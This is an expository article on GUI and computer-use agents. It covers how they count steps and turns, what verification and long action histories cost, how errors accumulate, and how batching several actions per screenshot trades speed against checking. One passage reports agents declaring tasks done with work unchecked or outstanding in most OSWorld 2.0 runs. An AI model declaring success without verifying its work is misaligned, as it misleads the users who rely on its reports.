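# Efficiency and verification in the action sequences of GUI agents

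## How a GUI agent acts, and what counts as a step

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task by operating software through its graphical user interface (GUI), using the same windows, buttons, menus and text fields as a person would. The user writes a request, for instance to file an expense claim from a folder of receipts, and the agent clicks, types and scrolls to complete it. On a desktop, such a system is usually called a "computer-use agent". OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use are commercial examples, and many others are open source. Because the agent works through the screen, it can use programs that other software has no other way to operate, such as an old company portal. It also has to keep looking at the screen, and how often it looks affects how long a task takes, what it costs and which mistakes go unnoticed.

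### One turn of the cycle

Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of the field, write the agent's choice of what to do next as

$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t).$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $m_t$ is what the agent has kept from earlier, and $\pi$ is the rule that picks the action $a_t$. In practice, $\pi$ is usually a large model that reads text and images. The action changes the state of the computer, which produces a new observation $o_{t+1}$, and the cycle repeats. One pass of observing, deciding and acting is a turn.

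The observation is usually a screenshot, but it can also be an accessibility tree, a structured list of interface elements with their roles, names and positions. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of desktop tasks, gave agents either or both. The raw tree could run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, so *OSWorld* reduced it to a table of each element's tag, name, text, position and size. Another format, Set-of-Marks, draws numbered boxes over the screenshot so that the model can answer with a number instead of coordinates. All of these formats show only part of the computer's state. For example, a web form on the screen doesn't show what the server has stored.

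Some GUI agents use separate models to plan an action and to locate its target on the screen. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) timed two open-source agents of this kind, Agent S2 and GTA1. In both, a large planner model reads the screenshot and the task history, then writes an instruction in words, such as "click the Amount field". A smaller vision model then converts the described target into screen coordinates, which is called grounding. Planning and grounding can fail separately. In one GTA1 run, the planner correctly called for a click on the blue "Open" button in a code editor, but the grounding model kept missing the button, and the agent used up 100 steps without opening the folder. Other agents, such as ByteDance's UI-TARS, plan and ground in a single call to one model, but the cycle around that call is the same.

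Once the agent has coordinates, a controller program sends the click to the operating system. The test software often waits a moment before taking the next screenshot, because a half-loaded page would mislead the model. The cycle repeats until the agent ends the attempt or reaches a preset limit. In OSWorld, the agent can end the attempt with DONE if the task is finished or FAIL if it judges the task impossible. Another special action, WAIT, lets time pass.

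### Actions, turns and steps

An action is one primitive operation, such as a click, a key press, a scroll or a shell command. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a much longer successor to the first benchmark, reports that clicks made up 27.4% of agents' actions, terminal commands 24.7%, keyboard shortcuts 14.0% and waiting 13.9%.

Suppose an expense form has three empty fields, for date, amount and account code, and a Submit button. Completing and submitting it takes seven actions: a click and some typing for each field, then a click on Submit. An agent that performs one action per turn needs seven turns and seven screenshots. But all four targets are visible from the start, and filling in one field does not move the others, so an agent that can issue several actions at a time (batching) can complete the form in one turn. In the notation above, $a_t$ becomes a list of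 actions all based on the same $o_t$, and the model does not receive the six intermediate screens.

Whether one turn is enough depends on the interface. If the account-code field opens a menu, the first screenshot doesn't show the menu's entries, so the agent has to look again before it can choose one. Abhyankar and colleagues went through all of OSWorld's tasks by hand and grouped the actions that could run correctly from the same view. The average task took 13.2 actions but only 4.5 groups in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc, compared with 5.8 actions and 4.3 groups in the Chrome browser. The differences were smallest in applications where actions often open new windows or otherwise change the screen.

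Benchmarks use "step" to mean either an action or a turn, and the choice can change which of two agents appears to take fewer steps. Yuan and colleagues report tool calls, which are roughly actions, separately from steps, by which they mean turns. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 481.8 tool calls in 103 steps per task with batching, and 190.5 of each with one call per step. The batching agent therefore took a little over half as many turns but about two and a half times as many actions. A single action can also contain several operations. In OSWorld, an action is a snippet of Python code, which Xie and colleagues allow to contain loops, so a snippet that clicks fifty cells counts as one action.

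The same ambiguity affects the step budget, the number of steps a benchmark allows before it ends an attempt. Xie and colleagues set a budget of 15 for their benchmark, while Agent S2 ran on it with 50 and GTA1 with 100. *SEAM* (2026), a safety test for computer-use agents, allows one action per turn and 40 steps, for tasks whose shortest solution takes 10 to 12. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), an evaluation of web agents, sets a limit of 50 turns and counts any task unfinished by then as a failure. In *VISUALSKILL* (2026), which tests whether reference material helps agents use software, only actions that change the desktop count toward the budget; screenshots and look-ups don't. Under that rule, an agent that checks the screen three times between clicks has the same step count as one that never checks, although its user waits longer. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) doesn't need to define a step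 for its budget, because it gives agents an hour of clock time per puzzle objective and doesn't limit the number of actions.

Scores depend on the size of the budget as well as its unit. *SceneActBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in 3D scenes, rescored the same runs at budgets from 10 to 150 steps. Overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points, depending on the agent, and the ranking of the agents changed. Scores on some tasks hardly changed, while camera tasks gained 51.3 points on average. A ranking at one budget is therefore weak evidence about the ranking at another.

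### Where a check can go

Verification is any check that an action is right before it runs, that it had its intended effect, or that the task is complete.

A check before the action compares the agent's proposed action with the screen and the request. On the expense form, the check could confirm that the planned click falls inside the Amount field, or compare all three values with the receipt before the agent presses Submit. GTA1 has this kind of check at every step. Its planner produces several candidate actions in parallel, and a second model, the judge, picks the one to execute.

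After an action, an agent can check the new screen for the intended effect, such as whether an amount appeared in the Amount field rather than the date field. After each action, Agent S2 calls a model to examine the resulting screenshot and decide whether the action succeeded, then uses the answer in its next plan.

The remaining place to check is just before the agent declares the task done, when it has to compare the overall result with the original request. After filing a reimbursement claim, for example, it can open the list of filed claims and read the new entry. A confirmation page is not enough, because the filed claim can still contain wrong fields or lack documents. Yuan and colleagues make this point about a reimbursement task in OSWorld 2.0, where an agent read the account-code rules, compared the bank charges and submitted the report. They comment that "submission is not verification".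 Agents appear to skip this check often. Yuan and colleagues report that four models stopped too early in 75% to 83% of runs, depending on the model, meaning that the agent stopped or declared success with work outstanding, doubts unresolved or the result insufficiently checked. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, itself one of the four, labelled the runs and people then verified the labels, and the category is broad, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than their general level.

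Whether a check comes before or after an action matters more when the action is irreversible, because a later check can then only detect the damage. An action is reversible if someone can undo its effect with modest effort: the agent can delete a wrong amount and type the right one. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect, or only with far more effort than the action itself took, as with a payment or a sent message. Reversibility depends on the action's effect, so clicking Submit may be reversible on a portal that lets employees withdraw a claim and irreversible on one that pays out at once, even though the agent outputs the same click at a pair of coordinates.

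Agents also have no general way to undo an action. Abhyankar and colleagues observed that after a wrong step, GTA1 often took several more steps before its planner detected the error, and then tried to recover through new actions instead of returning directly to the last good state.

### OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0

Many of the measurements in this field come from these two test suites. Both run real applications inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose complete state the experimenters can save and restore. This makes even a disastrous action harmless in the test, but it also means that the set-up itself does not penalize mistakes that would be irreversible in real use any more than other mistakes.

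The original OSWorld has 369 tasks on the Ubuntu version of Linux, 268 of them within one application and 101 across several. The tasks are short, with a median of six elementary actions according to a review by the research organisation Epoch AI. Its example of a six-action task is filling the background layer of an open image with green. Students who had not seen the tasks or the software before took a median of 111.94 seconds per task and completed 72.36% of them correctly. The best model in 2024 completed 12.24%, and by June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a revised version. When the agent stops, a script written for the task checks the final state, such as the contents of a saved file or the cookies left in the browser. Thirty tasks are impossible by design, and the agent earns credit for recognising this.

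*OSWorld* scores from different dates are not strictly comparable. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site announced a major revision, OSWorld-Verified, on 28 July 2025, and Epoch AI found that about a tenth of the instructions changed again after that. Most evaluations also leave out eight tasks that need Google Drive, which is why many papers refer to 361 tasks. Not all the tasks are good tests of clicking and looking. Epoch AI judged that about 15% need only a terminal, and that scripts can replace much of the intended interface work in another 30%. It also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks.

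OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. A typical workflow involves email, a bank account, earlier records and a company portal, which the designers host themselves so that they can control and inspect the data. In some tasks a new message changes the requirements midway, and in some the agent should stop and ask a simulated user a question. The main results use a limit of 500 steps. Each step is a turn, so an agent that batches actions can perform far more than 500 of them.

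Yuan and colleagues score the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, which the agent can meet in any order. Most checkpoints are programmatic tests of files and records, but 11.53% of the total score comes from a model that judges matters such as whether an email suits its context. The binary score credits a task only if the agent completed it in full, while the partial score adds up the credit for each checkpoint met. Suppose a checker for the expense form gave equal weight to the date, the amount, the account code and submission. A claim submitted with only the account code wrong would score 0.75 on the partial measure and 0 on the binary one.

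Binary scores are much lower than partial scores in practice. Claude Opus 4.8 with batching had the best results on both, at 20.6% binary and 54.8% partial, while GPT-5.5 reached 13.0% and 49.5%. The binary score better indicates whether a user could leave the agent to do the job unsupervised. The partial score separates an agent that almost finished from one that achieved nothing, but filing a claim that is three-quarters right may be worse for the user than filing none.

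Final-state scoring also ignores the steps the agent took to reach that state. A wrong click that the agent later repairs does not lower the score, and neither does damage in a place the script does not inspect. For some of its tasks, OSWorld 2.0 adds separate checks for side effects, which are changes the task did not call for. One of these checks is for passwords or keys that the agent has exposed in its output.

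### Fewer turns, fewer looks

Taking fewer turns reduces waiting, since every turn includes at least one call to a large model. It also leaves fewer occasions for the model to choose badly or for the page to change while the model is deciding. But the agent sees the results of its actions less often. Suppose it issues all seven actions on the expense form from the first screenshot, and its click for the amount lands in the date field. Any check beforehand could only examine the empty form, and the next screenshot arrives after the claim has gone to the finance department. With one action per turn, the mistake would have been visible almost at once, but the form would have taken seven turns. An agent that fills in the fields in one turn, then checks the result and presses Submit in the next, needs only two turns and can still correct the misplaced amount before submitting.

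## What extra steps cost in time, money and errors

Calls to large models take up nearly all the time a GUI agent spends on a task, so extra turns are slow. Abhyankar and colleagues measured this on 39 OSWorld tasks with two 2025 systems, Agent S2 (planning with OpenAI's GPT-4.1) and GTA1 (planning with OpenAI's o3). One task was to create a remote-login account with access to a single folder. Agent S2 took 50 turns and over 40 minutes, while GTA1 took 54 turns and almost twice as long. In another task, an agent needed 12 minutes to double the line spacing of two paragraphs, which the researchers expect a person with basic computer experience to do in under 30 seconds.

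### Where the time goes

The two agents spent their time as follows.

| Part of the work | Agent S2 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the next action | 53.5% | 74.6% |
| Reflection (examining the result of the last action) | 33.6% | none |
| Judging (choosing among candidate actions) | none | 22.5% |
| Grounding | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Retrieving advice at the start of the task | 3.1% | none |
| Taking screenshots | 1.7% | 0.4% |
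| Performing the actions | 1.6% | 0.7% |

Clicking and typing took less than 2% of the time in both agents, so faster execution would save almost no time. Reflection took a third of Agent S2's time, so removing it would shorten a task by a third if the agent then performed the same actions. But without reflection, the agent may notice its mistakes later and need more turns, so the real saving could be smaller or zero.

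Newer systems of this design still spend much of each turn checking. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) timed Agent S3, a successor to Agent S2, with the model Qwen3.8-27B. Over 16 multi-turn episodes, an average turn included 15.3 seconds of text generation, 6.9 seconds of reflection, 2.5 seconds of context processing and 1.8 seconds of grounding. Reflection was about a quarter of this 26.5-second total. The paper also reports 85.5% lower latency for a rival agent it introduces, which avoids most of these calls. That figure covers only speed, so it is weak evidence that the checks were unnecessary.

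Reasoning less in each turn can also make an agent slower. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 50 OSWorld tasks at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. At low effort, the agent averaged 56 steps and 492 seconds per task. At medium effort, it generated more than twice as much text but averaged only 32.5 steps and 268 seconds, and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. The low-effort agent had wasted turns on repeated failures, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. With the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, going from low to medium effort on the same tasks raised the time from 127 to 250 seconds and left the score unchanged. Extra reasoning seems to save time only when it prevents enough wasted turns to offset the time it adds.

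A more detailed observation can save steps but makes each one slower. Abhyankar and colleagues gave Agent S2 the accessibility tree as well as the screenshot. Generating the tree took 3 to 26 seconds, and including it could add thousands of tokens to every prompt. The number of steps fell from 49 to 17 in the image editor GIMP but rose from 14 to 50 in LibreOffice Calc. They tested only one task per application, which is too few to tell which programs benefit.

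### Why cost grows faster than length

Later steps in this study took up to three times as long as early ones, because both agents included the screenshots, plans and feedback from all earlier turns in each new prompt.

Let $b$ be the number of tokens that every prompt needs, for the instructions and the current screenshot, and let $h$ be the number that each earlier turn adds. The prompt at turn $k$ then has $b + h(k-1)$ tokens. Adding these up over $n$ turns gives

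$$T(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(b + h(k-1)\bigr) = nb + h\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

The first term grows in proportion to the number of turns, but the second grows roughly with its square. For example, if $b = 2{,}000$ and $h = 1{,}500$, 10 turns use 87,500 input tokens and 50 turns use about 1.94 million, which is 22 times as many tokens for five times as many turns. Cutting turns from a long task therefore saves more tokens than cutting the same number from a short one. Reducing the 50-turn task to 40 turns saves 687,500 tokens, nearly eight times what the whole 10-turn task uses.

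The itemised costs that Abhyankar and colleagues report for GTA1 total about $307 for the 39 tasks, and input tokens account for about 69% of that. This works out to $7.87 per task, but they also state an average of $2.43. The higher average is probably right, because the itemised costs match the token counts and prices listed with them. GTA1 is expensive because it makes at least four planning calls in every turn.

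Prefix caching lowers the price of repeated history. If a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider reuses its stored computation for that part. *Silent and Costly* (2026), a study of mistakes in the use of caching, reports that this can cut the price of cached input to about a tenth of the normal rate. With a sliding history window, the agent instead sends only the last few turns. The table applies both methods to the example above. It assumes that a provider charges the full price for $b$ every time and for each turn's record when it first enters the history, then a tenth of the price each time that record appears again.

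| Treatment of history | 10 turns | 50 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no caching | 87,500 | 1,937,500 | 7,625,000 |
| Full history with caching | 38,900 | 349,900 | 1,076,150 |
| Last three turns only, no caching | 56,000 | 316,000 | 641,000 |

*Input cost, expressed as the number of full-price tokens*

Caching divides most of the quadratic term by ten but doesn't remove it, so the cost per turn still rises. With a window, the cost per turn stops rising once the window is full. The two methods interfere with each other because dropping the oldest turn changes the text immediately after the fixed instructions, so only the instructions still match the stored prefix.

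*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested caching in over 500 sessions with web-search agents that had 10,000-token instructions. Caching reduced the cost by 41% to 80% and the wait for the first token of an answer by 13% to 31%, depending on the provider, but caching everything could increase latency. These agents did not operate a GUI, and screenshots may change the savings. Caching also doesn't speed up writing the answer, which Abhyankar and colleagues expect to become the main bottleneck once caching is in place.

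An agent that sees only a window of recent steps may forget something it needs. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks on desktops, phones and the web, gave agents the current screenshot and the three most recent steps. Agents lost information copied from one application before they could use it in another, and in one banking task an agent submitted the same transfer twice. A short memory makes such errors more likely, but it may not be their only cause. Compressing older steps is a compromise between keeping and dropping them. SimpAgent, one of the systems Bai and colleagues review, compresses past screenshots into 64 tokens.

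### How errors accumulate

A longer sequence also has more steps that can fail. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task. The probability of completing all $n$ steps is $p^n$. At 99% per step, this is 74% for 30 steps and 5% for 300. In *ComponentBench*, a benchmark of individual interface elements such as date pickers and sliders, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the same calculation for five critical interactions. If each succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of completing all five is about 33%.

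The calculation is a fair warning about long tasks but a poor predictor of an agent's success rate, partly because steps differ greatly in difficulty. Guan and colleagues found nine types of element that people operate in one or two steps but that agents handle successfully less than 60% of the time. On average, agents succeeded at resizing table columns 24.4% of the time. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents used more steps on workflows that take people longer, but length alone does not explain the results. Many workflows that a skilled person finishes in under half an hour were still hard for agents because they require quick reactions to the screen or checks across different media.

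The formula can also overestimate success. In *UI-CUBE*, Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues (2025) tested five agents on simple interface tasks and complex business workflows. The researchers work for UiPath, which built three of the agents. At standard HD resolution, UiPath's agent with GPT-5 completed 91.2% of the simple tasks, using about 9 steps on each, and 28.4% of the complex tasks, using about 70. If every step were equally reliable, the result on simple tasks would imply a success rate of just under half on the complex ones. This is a rough estimate from averages, but it suggests that the individual steps in the complex tasks were also harder. Cristescu and colleagues attribute the drop to agents' weak memory and planning. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because people's accuracy also fell, from 97.9% to 61.2%, partly because they had to write out structured data by hand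 and one mistake could invalidate an entire run.

Failures are not independent either, since GTA1 repeated its grounding errors in long loops, as when it kept missing the "Open" button in the code editor. Such loops appeared in 23% of its failures. In a task to make Bing the default search engine, the agent entered ten of them and wasted 72 of its 100 steps. The longest loop took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. Grounding itself takes little time, but each error triggers another round of planning and judging. When Abhyankar and colleagues counted that wasted time as grounding time, grounding's share of GTA1's total time rose from 2% to 12%.

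They also built a simple loop detector that compares consecutive steps on four features: the planner's text, the action, the coordinates and the screenshot. If at least two features nearly match, the steps count as part of a loop. In tasks that failed after more than 50 steps, loops made up 66% of the steps. Guan and colleagues likewise found that 55.8% of failed attempts on *ComponentBench* ended in a repeated action, but they treat the loop as a symptom. An agent that cannot set a slider to the required value keeps trying, and stopping the loop would save time without teaching it to use the slider.

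The share of tasks with no failed steps depends on how failures cluster as well as on the average failure rate. If an agent fails on 1% of all steps in a set of 300-step tasks, and the failures fall at random, about 5% of the tasks contain none. If the same number of failures all fall within a tenth of the tasks, 90% of the tasks contain none.

The formula also leaves out repair. If an agent that is 99% reliable per step notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps leave an unrepaired error, and its chance of completing 300 steps rises from 5% to 74%. Actual repair rates are hard to establish. GTA1 got out of 54% of its grounding loops, abandoned its approach in 37% and ran out of steps in 9%. These figures cover only one kind of error, in tasks that it went on to fail. An agent cannot repair an error that is an irreversible action.

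Finally, $p^n$ counts every step as a risk, although many steps change nothing. On the expense form, taking a new screenshot before Submit lowers the predicted chance of success, even though a screenshot cannot misfile the claim. A better estimate would count the actions that can do lasting harm and include the probability that the agent catches each error in time. Under that estimate, removing a step improves reliability if the step is a redundant click but can reduce it if the step is a check.

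### Agents compared with people

*UI-CUBE* also reports that the five agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks, and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones. The smaller ratio on complex tasks is not clear evidence of better efficiency, because the agents completed so few of them and, if the ratio includes failed attempts, giving up early would lower it. These ratios can't be compared with Abhyankar and colleagues' claim that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. Their figure comes from dividing an agent's success rate by its Weighted Efficiency Score, which also penalises failures, so it is not a ratio of steps.

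*ComponentBench* reports both how many tasks an agent solved and how many it solved in no more steps than a person. With screenshots only and a limit of 20 steps, GPT-5.4 solved 83.8% of the tasks, but only 48.1% within the human step count. Gemini 3 Flash solved 85.4%, and 65.0% within the human step count. The human standard is demanding because one person performed every task twice and the researchers kept the shorter recording.

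Agents were slower than a person even when they took about as many steps. The fastest configuration, GPT-5.4 mini with numbered boxes drawn over the screenshot, took 3.7 times as long as the human reference, although agents using this format typically needed about the same number of steps. The slowest configuration took 21.5 times as long. On a harder version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 67.4 seconds per solved task, compared with 7.1 seconds for the person. Most of the delay in tasks like these comes from the length of each turn, which removing unnecessary steps can do little to shorten.

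Step counts don't reliably predict how long a task takes, even for people. Shen and colleagues timed people on *OS-Omni*'s tasks. Android tasks had the fewest steps, at 45.63 per task, but took 207 seconds, while macOS tasks had 89.43 steps and took 165 seconds. That is about 4.5 seconds per step on Android and 1.8 on macOS. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly each platform responds, how long applications take to open and how much people have to inspect or verify.

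The fastest agents of late 2026 have largely closed the speed gap with humans on short desktop tasks. In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort took about 90 seconds per OSWorld task, compared with a human median of 112 seconds, and scored 90.8%, including partial credit. On OSWorld 2.0, where the human median is about 1.6 hours, Astra at high effort took 914 seconds (about 15 minutes), scored 75.0% and cost $7.39 per task. These comparisons are loose, because Aggarwal and colleagues used a selection of tasks from each benchmark and report average rather than median times. Still, the 40-minute runs of 2025 are a poor guide to how long the best current systems take.

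Agents remain slow on tasks that require a fast response. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), which tests agents under a running clock, found that people playing games acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. People succeeded in 72.0% of the games and the best agent in 31.7%. On web tasks, however, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52.2% and people in 7.3%, perhaps because people needed more time to read unfamiliar rules.

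### Waiting for an agent and supervising it

A slow agent wastes little of its user's time if the user can safely do something else in the meantime. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a technology company who use AI agents daily and wait from 15 seconds to several minutes for them. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, although this felt like wasted time. One had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media, sometimes for longer than they had intended. Unpredictable waits made it hard to decide whether to stay or leave. Most of the agents wrote code, did research or generated media, so the study is indirect evidence about GUI agents, but a 90-second desktop task is within the same range of waits.

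Users who watch an agent can still miss its errors. Participants found the agents' running logs hard to follow, and one with no technical background could not judge the work and said "I basically trust it." Pu and colleagues then built a side chat that points out the agent's decisions as it runs. In a 16-person study, participants switched away from the task less and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but reported a higher mental workload.

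*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes people working with CowPilot, a system that lets a person take over from a web agent in the browser. Their interventions lasted only about 14 to 24 seconds, but they had to monitor the agent continuously to know when to step in. When asked whether they had finished sooner than they would have alone, they gave an average rating of 4.05, which the researchers describe as neutral. The agent worked at the same pace throughout and could not ask for help when it was unsure. Approval prompts at selected actions would reduce the need for monitoring, but only if they appear when the user needs to step in.

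Whether the agent saves the user time depends on how much supervision it needs. If a task takes the agent 90 seconds and would take the user 112, a user who watches the whole run saves about 20 seconds, and any correction could use that up. If a 15-minute run replaces an hour and a half of work, the user could watch all of it, spend another hour checking and repairing the result, and still save time.

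## Taking several actions from one screenshot

Calls to large models take up nearly all of an agent's working time, so batching speeds the agent up by getting more actions out of each call. The model outputs a list of actions, a controller performs them in order, and the model receives a new screenshot only after the last one. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes Qwen-UI-Agent, an Alibaba GUI agent whose model sets the length of the list each turn. The list can mix clicks with shell commands, and the model receives all the commands' outputs together at the end.

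### When a batch is safe

A batch of actions is safe if the screenshot already shows every target and no action moves, hides or changes the target of a later one. Filling in the three fields on the expense form meets this condition, as does an example from Abhyankar and colleagues in which the agent clicks a spreadsheet cell, types a formula and fills the column.

Typing also depends on earlier actions, because text goes to whichever field has the keyboard focus. If the click on the Amount field misses, the amount ends up somewhere else and the rest of the batch still runs. The content of an action can also depend on an earlier result. For example, the portal might convert a foreign amount into euros, and the agent might have to copy the converted figure into another field. Both fields are visible and neither moves, but the screenshot doesn't yet show the figure to type.

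If applied strictly, the condition also rules out batches that work well in practice. For example, an agent that presses Ctrl+F, types a phrase and presses Enter is typing into a search box that was not in the screenshot. The box appears so reliably that waiting to see it would waste a turn. Whether such a batch works depends on whether the model can predict the intermediate screens.

A simple model shows how quickly this becomes risky. Suppose the first action is safe because the screenshot is fresh, and each later action finds the interface as predicted with probability $q$, provided the earlier ones did. If nothing checks the interface in between, the chance that a batch of $K$ actions runs into an unexpected screen is $1 - q^{K-1}$. With $q = 0.9$, this is 19% for three actions and 61% for ten. If a controller could detect every mismatch and stop there, the expected number of actions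 performed would be

$$1 + q + \dots + q^{K-1} = \frac{1-q^K}{1-q},$$

which is 2.7 for a batch of three and 6.5 for a batch of ten. With $q = 0.99$, a batch of ten gets through 9.6 actions on average. Long batches therefore make sense only where the interface is very predictable.

### How much batching different programs allow

The action groups in *OSWorld-Human*, by Abhyankar and colleagues, suggest how many actions an agent can take from one screenshot. Two graduate students worked out the sequences, checked each other's work and performed the actions in the test environment.

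| Application | Actions per task | Groups per task | Actions per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc | 13.2 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 7.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| LibreOffice Impress | 7.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Operating system | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| VS Code | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Thunderbird | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| GIMP | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| VLC | 5.1 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Chrome | 5.8 | 4.3 | 1.3 |

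*The last column divides the first average by the second.*

Grouping removes about two-thirds of the turns in Calc, where the grid stays in place while the agent fills in cells, and about a quarter in Chrome, where actions more often open a new page or menu. Short tasks also leave fewer turns to remove. GIMP tasks averaged only 2.8 actions, so even perfect grouping saves less than one turn per task.

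An agent's groups may be smaller than these, because the students already knew the route when they drew the boundaries, and an agent that is still looking for the right menu needs extra screenshots. But an agent that predicts screens it hasn't seen, as in the Ctrl+F example, can form larger groups than the students did.

### Checking between actions without calling the model

A controller can examine the interface between actions even if the model doesn't. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UFO²*, describe a Windows agent from Microsoft that does this under the name "speculative multi-action execution". It works as follows:

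1. The model reads the interface and predicts several actions, each consisting of a control and an operation, such as a click on the Paste button.
2. Before each action, the controller asks Windows, through its accessibility interface, whether the control is visible and enabled.
3. If it is, the controller performs the action and reads the interface again.
4. If it isn't, the controller stops, reports which actions it completed, and has the model make a new plan from the current state.

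In one example, the model planned to click Paste, then Quick Style, then a table style called Grid Filled. After the second click, the controller could no longer find the Grid Filled control, so it stopped and returned the partial result. These checks take little time compared with a model call, which took about ten seconds in this system.

The name comes from processors, which start work on instructions before it is clear whether a program will need them. A processor can discard results that turn out not to be needed, but UFO² can't undo a click, so its check can only prevent the next one.

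Zhang and colleagues compared this mode with one action per turn on two sets of Windows tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1.

| Tasks and model | Success, single | Success, batched | Turns, single | Turns, batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Agent Arena, GPT-4o | 23.4% | 23.4% | 10.00 | 8.78 |
| Windows Agent Arena, o1 | 25.3% | 24.7% | 9.95 | 8.85 |
| OSWorld-W, GPT-4o | 22.4% | 24.5% | 13.30 | 7.40 |
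| OSWorld-W, o1 | 24.5% | 26.5% | 6.80 | 3.30 |

Windows Agent Arena has 154 tasks and OSWorld-W has 49, so each of the three differences in success amounts to a single task. The turn counts cover only tasks that the agent completed in both modes, about 30 in Windows Agent Arena and 10 in OSWorld-W. The largest saving, 51.5%, comes from those 10 tasks. Zhang and colleagues also describe it as a cut in inference cost, but they counted model calls, and a call that plans several actions generates more text.

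OSWorld-W may have benefited more because over half of its tasks involve office programs, where the *OSWorld-Human* groups were large. The comparison doesn't test this explanation.

### What the check misses

Checking that a control is visible and enabled doesn't show that it still does what it did when the model chose it. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) gives an example from web pages, where agents often refer to elements by number. After a page redraws, number 10 can be a "Delete" button instead of a "Cancel" button. Both buttons are visible and enabled, so a check like the one in UFO² would allow the click if it relied on that number. UFO² gives controls stable identifiers, which should make this mistake less likely, but it could still press an "OK" button whose effect had changed because an earlier action selected a different file.

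Vardanyan's remedy attaches a version number to every reference, so that 1:10 means element 10 in the first reading of the page. If the page has a newer version, the controller refuses the action. This works poorly with batching. If each action in a batch creates a new version, the controller will refuse the second action even when nothing important has changed. If the version stays fixed until the batch ends, the check will miss any changes during the batch. Comparing the button's current label with the label the model saw would work better here, although it wouldn't catch the "OK" button.

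UFO² also checks only whether the next control is visible and enabled, not whether the last action worked. For example, a date field might convert 03/04 to 3 April when the receipt was from 4 March. The batch would still continue, because the next control, the Amount field, is visible and enabled.

Some programs don't give the controller enough information to check. Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw much of their interface on a canvas that exposes no individual elements. Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler version of their agent on Windows Agent Arena and attributed more than 62% of its failures to undetected controls, often because the program did not follow accessibility standards. The full version adds a vision model to find such controls.

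### Filling in a long form

Forms suit batching best, and Vardanyan tested one with 28 fields, including text boxes, dropdowns and radio buttons. His browser agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, filled it in once with batches and once field by field. Batching cut the number of tool calls from 38 to 10, the time from 245.1 to 104.5 seconds and the tokens from about 260,000 to 154,000. A tool call can contain a whole batch, so the number of calls roughly matches the number of turns.

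Batching cut time by a smaller proportion than it cut calls because each call did more work, taking about 10.5 seconds on average instead of 6.5. The saving is still large, but it was measured on one form, and Vardanyan founded the company behind the agent. The comparison also leaves out how many fields each method filled in correctly.

The agent read the page through the accessibility tree, which gave it all the fields at once, including those further down the page. An agent relying on screenshots would have had to scroll to those fields, and it couldn't safely click one before knowing where scrolling had put it.

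### Letting the model decide where to stop

Qwen-UI-Agent relies on the model to judge how many actions it can take before it needs a new screenshot. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, the model tends to end a batch when its next decision depends on a new screenshot, a command's output, a dialog or an error. The researchers observed this behaviour after training and did not program it as a rule.

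In one run, the agent filled in an email and opened the attachment picker in a single batch of 21 actions, then stopped to look at the picker. In another, it moved an object on the screen and, in the same batch, ran a command that read the object's new state to check the move. The model saw the result of that check only after the batch finished.

The batches contained 3.1 actions on average on both the revised OSWorld tasks and OSWorld 2.0. They appeared in 88.9% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, the longer benchmark, and in 62.1% of the revised OSWorld tasks. Most contained only interface actions, but a fifth of the OSWorld 2.0 batches also included shell commands.

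The number of turns this saves is unclear because the report describes the share of batched actions in two ways. In its analysis, batched actions made up 39.6% and 41.6% of all actions on the two benchmarks, but its introduction refers to over 40% of "action outputs". If 40% of individual actions belong to batches of 3.1, then 100 actions take about 73 turns, a saving of 27%. If 40% of the model's outputs are batches, then 100 turns contain about 184 actions, a saving of 46%. Both figures assume that the agent would have performed the same actions one at a time.

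On OSWorld 2.0, Qwen-UI-Agent completed 13.9% of the tasks, while MiniMax M3, taking one action per turn, completed 4.6%. Qwen-UI-Agent took 58.4% fewer steps, which works out to about 136 steps per task. These are different models with different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batching.

### The same model with and without batching

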